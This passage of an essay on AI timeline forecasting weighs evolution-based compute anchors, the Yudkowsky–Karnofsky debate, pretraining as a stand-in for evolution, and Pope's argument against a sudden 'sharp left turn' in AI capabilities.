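The figure for Claude comes from its developer, Anthropic. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that the figure includes models that set new performance records. A commenter on backslashN's Shortform (2026) points out that "most" does not rule out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more. The other totals are outside estimates, because developers usually keep the actual totals secret.

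These runs are much closer to Cotra's lowest anchors. After Cotra's upward adjustment, the lifetime anchor was about 10^27 FLOP, which GPT-6 Astra has roughly reached. If algorithms have tripled in efficiency every year since 2020, 10^27 FLOP now achieves as much as about 7 × 10^29 FLOP did in 2020. That is close to Cotra's estimate of 10^30 FLOP for training a brain-sized network on tasks lasting minutes or less. Even with this allowance, the evolution anchor is eleven orders of magnitude higher.

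The allowance is also questionable for this anchor because researchers measured the improvement in networks trained by gradient descent. A better way to train a language model doesn't necessarily make mutation and selection more efficient.

Epoch AI finds that training computation for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, a run of 10^41 FLOP would be about twenty years away, but the pace can't last that long on anything like current hardware. The largest data centre Epoch AI knows of has the computing power of about 700,000 H100 chips and uses 1.1 gigawatts. Running at full speed for a year, it could perform about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. It would take 45 million such data centres to perform even 10^36 FLOP in a year, the reduced requirement Cotra projected for 2100, and they would use more than a quarter as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun.

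### What forecasters use now

Computation on this scale has already produced very capable systems. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which requires systems to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. The model can also carry out long tasks on a computer and has helped solve old open problems in mathematics.

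Forecasters have brought their dates forward accordingly. Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022, and the retrospective's guess is that her median is earlier now. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Everyone who wrote the update thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development.

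Neither the retrospective nor the AI Futures Project relies on an evolution anchor. The project's main evidence is an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one company. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published an updated version of Cotra's model in 2023, and John Crox put newer data into it in 2025. Crox estimated the computation needed to automate the whole economy from the share of AI research that existing systems could do. This lowered the estimate from 10^36 FLOP to about 2 × 10^32 FLOP. The lower estimate and faster growth in computation moved the model's date to about 2030. Forecasters no longer have to guess from biology, as they did when AI could do very little, because they can extrapolate from AI itself.

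If human-level AI arrives after a run of 10^28 FLOP, that will confirm that 10^41 FLOP was more than enough. It won't test the recapitulation premise, because the system will have learned by gradient descent from material that people made. It might also make such a test less likely, since nobody would need to fund a very expensive selection experiment to get human-level AI.

### Yudkowsky, Karnofsky and a bound that has to work

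Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, rejected biological anchors altogether in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). His main objection was that different processes use computation differently, so the amount one used is a poor guide to how much another will need. Yudkowsky said he had already dismissed an evolution-based estimate in 2006, without foreseeing the success of gradient descent. He thought that rerunning evolution would take an enormous amount of computation and would appeal mainly to people with no idea how to design a mind.

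Yudkowsky also cited Platt's law, a half-serious rule that forecasters always place powerful AI thirty years away. Cotra's median, published in 2020, was around 2050.

Karnofsky replied that this proved little. His own median was forty years away, and some people who had read the same report expected transformative AI within fifteen years. He added that a forecast can resemble earlier ones without being wrong. In 1988 Moravec predicted human-level machines between 2010 and 2020, a forecast Karnofsky considered impressive for its time.

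Karnofsky answered the main objection by saying that Cotra's dates are soft upper bounds, since somebody may find a method that needs less computation before the more demanding one becomes affordable. But this works only if the more demanding method would succeed, which Yudkowsky had already disputed. He suspected that a network with GPT's exact design, enlarged to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. Karnofsky thought that something close to that design, with decades of further work, would probably be enough.

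So far, Karnofsky has the stronger case about the design. Language models have improved far beyond GPT-3, and according to the retrospective, there has been no change of paradigm on the scale that Yudkowsky seemed to expect. But Yudkowsky has the stronger case about dates, since Karnofsky's median was about 2060, while Yudkowsky had offered, not entirely seriously, to bet at even odds on 2030.

Yudkowsky's prediction about GPT is hard to score exactly because developers have since added a long stage of reinforcement learning to the 2021 recipe. Radar Digital reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better result than its reasoning model o3 in the first stage of training, but scored lower on an index of capabilities, with 137 to o3's 149.

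Yudkowsky's doubt about whether the compute-heavy method works is more serious for the evolution anchor than for the networks he was discussing. People have now trained those networks and seen what they can do, but nobody has run selection at anything close to the anchor's scale. Karnofsky's defence of the bound still holds because results from gradient descent support it. His stronger claim, that a rerun of evolution proves AI feasible, has gained no such support since 2021.

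### Does pretraining stand in for evolution?

One way to connect the success of language models with evolution is to treat their training as a substitute for evolution. In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict text. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the quantity that this stage reduces as a measure of how well a model can compress the information in text.

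Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called pretraining "crappy evolution" in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A zebra can run within minutes of its birth, so it must inherit much of that ability. Engineers don't know how to repeat the evolution that produced the zebra, but they can train a network to imitate text from the internet. This training gives the network a starting point for learning other things, as genes do for the zebra.

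Patel objected that a genome is too small to contain much knowledge, so evolution must mainly have supplied a way of learning. Worden's estimate that a brain's design contains at most about a megabyte of information supports this. By comparison, a language model with only a billion parameters takes up about two gigabytes. Karpathy partly agreed, saying that pretraining gives a model both knowledge and some ability to learn, and that the model might be better off with less of the knowledge.

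Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, discussed the same comparison with Patel a month later. He thought that pretraining resembles both evolution and childhood in some ways, but differs from them in the huge amount of data it needs. Someone who hears 20,000 words a day for fifteen years hears about 110 million. Developers train large language models on more than ten trillion words and word fragments, roughly 100,000 times as many. Yet teenagers understand what they do know more reliably than the models do.

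Evolution could explain the difference if people inherited the relevant knowledge. Sutskever found that plausible for sight and movement, which our ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years, but not for mathematics or programming, which are too recent. People learn these quickly too, which suggests that the human brain has a better method of learning.

If Sutskever is right, pretraining has not reproduced the most useful thing that evolution produced, and it makes up for a weaker method of learning with an enormous amount of text. If Karpathy is right, pretraining does part of what evolution did, but only because it can copy from people who had already evolved. Under either view, a forecaster cannot count GPT-6 Astra as a rerun of evolution that used a hundred-trillionth of the computation.

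### Searching for a learner

Jeff Clune, who helped develop POET, proposed in *AI-GAs* (2019) that researchers should stop designing general intelligence piece by piece and build an algorithm that generates it. An outer search would look for network designs, learning methods and suitable training environments, and each candidate would learn during its own lifetime, as animals do. Clune's main evidence that this can work is that evolution, a simple outer process, produced human brains.

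The best objection is that testing each candidate may take too much computation. If judging a candidate requires as much learning as a person does, or about 10^24 FLOP on Cotra's figures, the computation used to train GPT-6 Astra would be enough to test about a thousand candidates, or ten generations of a hundred. Clune's search can start with small learners and easy tasks, and AutoML-Zero found gradient descent that way. But a learning method that does well for a minute may not be the best one over twenty years.

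Experience with two-level training is also discouraging. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, describes a well-known method that trained a network to be good at learning new tasks. The method used 10 to 40 times as much computation for the inner learning as for the outer, but other researchers later removed almost all of the inner learning and got about the same performance. Pope concludes that developers do better to use their computation on one large model than to divide it among millions of small ones with slightly different designs.

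Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, questioned the comparison between evolution and AI development in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). In Byrnes's view, a genome corresponds to the source code of a machine-learning program, and a lifetime of learning corresponds to training. Programmers write the source code themselves. They may let a computer search for a few settings, such as the size of each training step, but they don't leave the whole learning algorithm to blind search. On this view, the amount of computation evolution used is a poor guide to how much programmers will need, because they use human understanding in place of evolution's search over genomes.

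Byrnes's argument is weaker if the programmers hand their work to machines. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), reports that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish attributes many recent gains to better algorithms and expects faster progress as AI takes over more of the research on them. An automated outer search may therefore arrive, but it will probably look more like AlphaEvolve than natural selection, with a language model proposing informed changes. Clune would then be right about the automation, but this would not support the claim that a simple search is enough.

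Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind made a related argument in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024). They define open-endedness by reference to an observer who tries to predict what a system will produce next. The system has to meet two conditions:

- **Novelty:** if the observer stops learning, the system's later products become harder and harder to predict.
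- **Learnability:** the more of the system's history the observer has studied, the easier a given product is to predict.

Hughes and colleagues argue that a superhuman AI has to be open-ended, because it must make discoveries that are new to people and that people can still learn from. A television showing random static doesn't meet the learning condition, because watching it doesn't help anyone predict the next image. A machine that keeps printing the same encyclopaedia produces nothing new. A research community meets both conditions, since we wouldn't understand its future discoveries today but could if we studied the work in between.

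This definition avoids some problems with counting genes, but it depends on the choice of observer. A system can also meet it without getting any closer to intelligence, as an endless series of ever more intricate puzzles might. The argument gives little support to blind selection either, because Hughes and colleagues want to start from models trained on human data and list evolutionary algorithms as only one of several ways to continue, alongside reinforcement learning. Models that combine human data with reinforcement learning have since helped to solve open mathematical problems, so artificial evolution is evidently not the only way to make discoveries.

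### Humanity's sudden rise

Some writers instead infer from evolution that AI will improve suddenly. Brains grew gradually over millions of years, and then people went from stone tools to spacecraft in a very short time by evolutionary standards. These writers argue that training may likewise produce a system that suddenly starts to improve much faster than training could improve it. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares called such a jump the "sharp left turn".

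Pope replies that humanity's rise had a specific cause that AI development doesn't share. An animal learns throughout its life, but almost everything it learned disappears when it dies. Only its genes pass to the next generation, and selection changes those very slowly. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in the twenty years evolution takes to make a single step.

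Culture let people keep some of this learning. Pope supposes that only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns survives in the culture. Even then, knowledge would accumulate about 100,000 times as fast as it did through genes. Progress sped up suddenly because nearly everything that brains learned had previously been lost, and culture began to preserve some of it. Pope argues that AI training has no comparable loss, because developers put most of their computation into a single large model and keep the result.

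The best objection to Pope is that AI systems do discard a lot of what they learn. A model that spends hours working out how a company's software fits together usually loses that knowledge when the session ends, unless somebody saves its notes. Thousands of copies may work out the same thing on the same day. If developers found a good way to merge what the copies learn into one model, AI would gain something like culture and might improve abruptly.

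But this waste is far smaller than the one that culture reduced. In a year, the largest data centre on Epoch AI's list could perform about twenty times the computation used to train GPT-6 Astra. Even if it only ran copies of the model, and developers saved everything the copies learned, the gain would come from about twenty times the training computation. The waste that culture reduced was, on Pope's figures, about a billion adjustments for every step evolution took. Using several such data centres would raise the ratio above twenty, but not to a billion.

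Pope still thinks that AI could improve very quickly, either by doing AI research or by gathering its own training data. He expects both to be less abrupt than the arrival of culture, and easier to study in advance because people can already experiment with early versions. The AI Futures Project's forecast depends on AI doing AI research. We can judge that forecast by measuring how much AI speeds up its developers' work, but not by how quickly humans advanced in prehistory.
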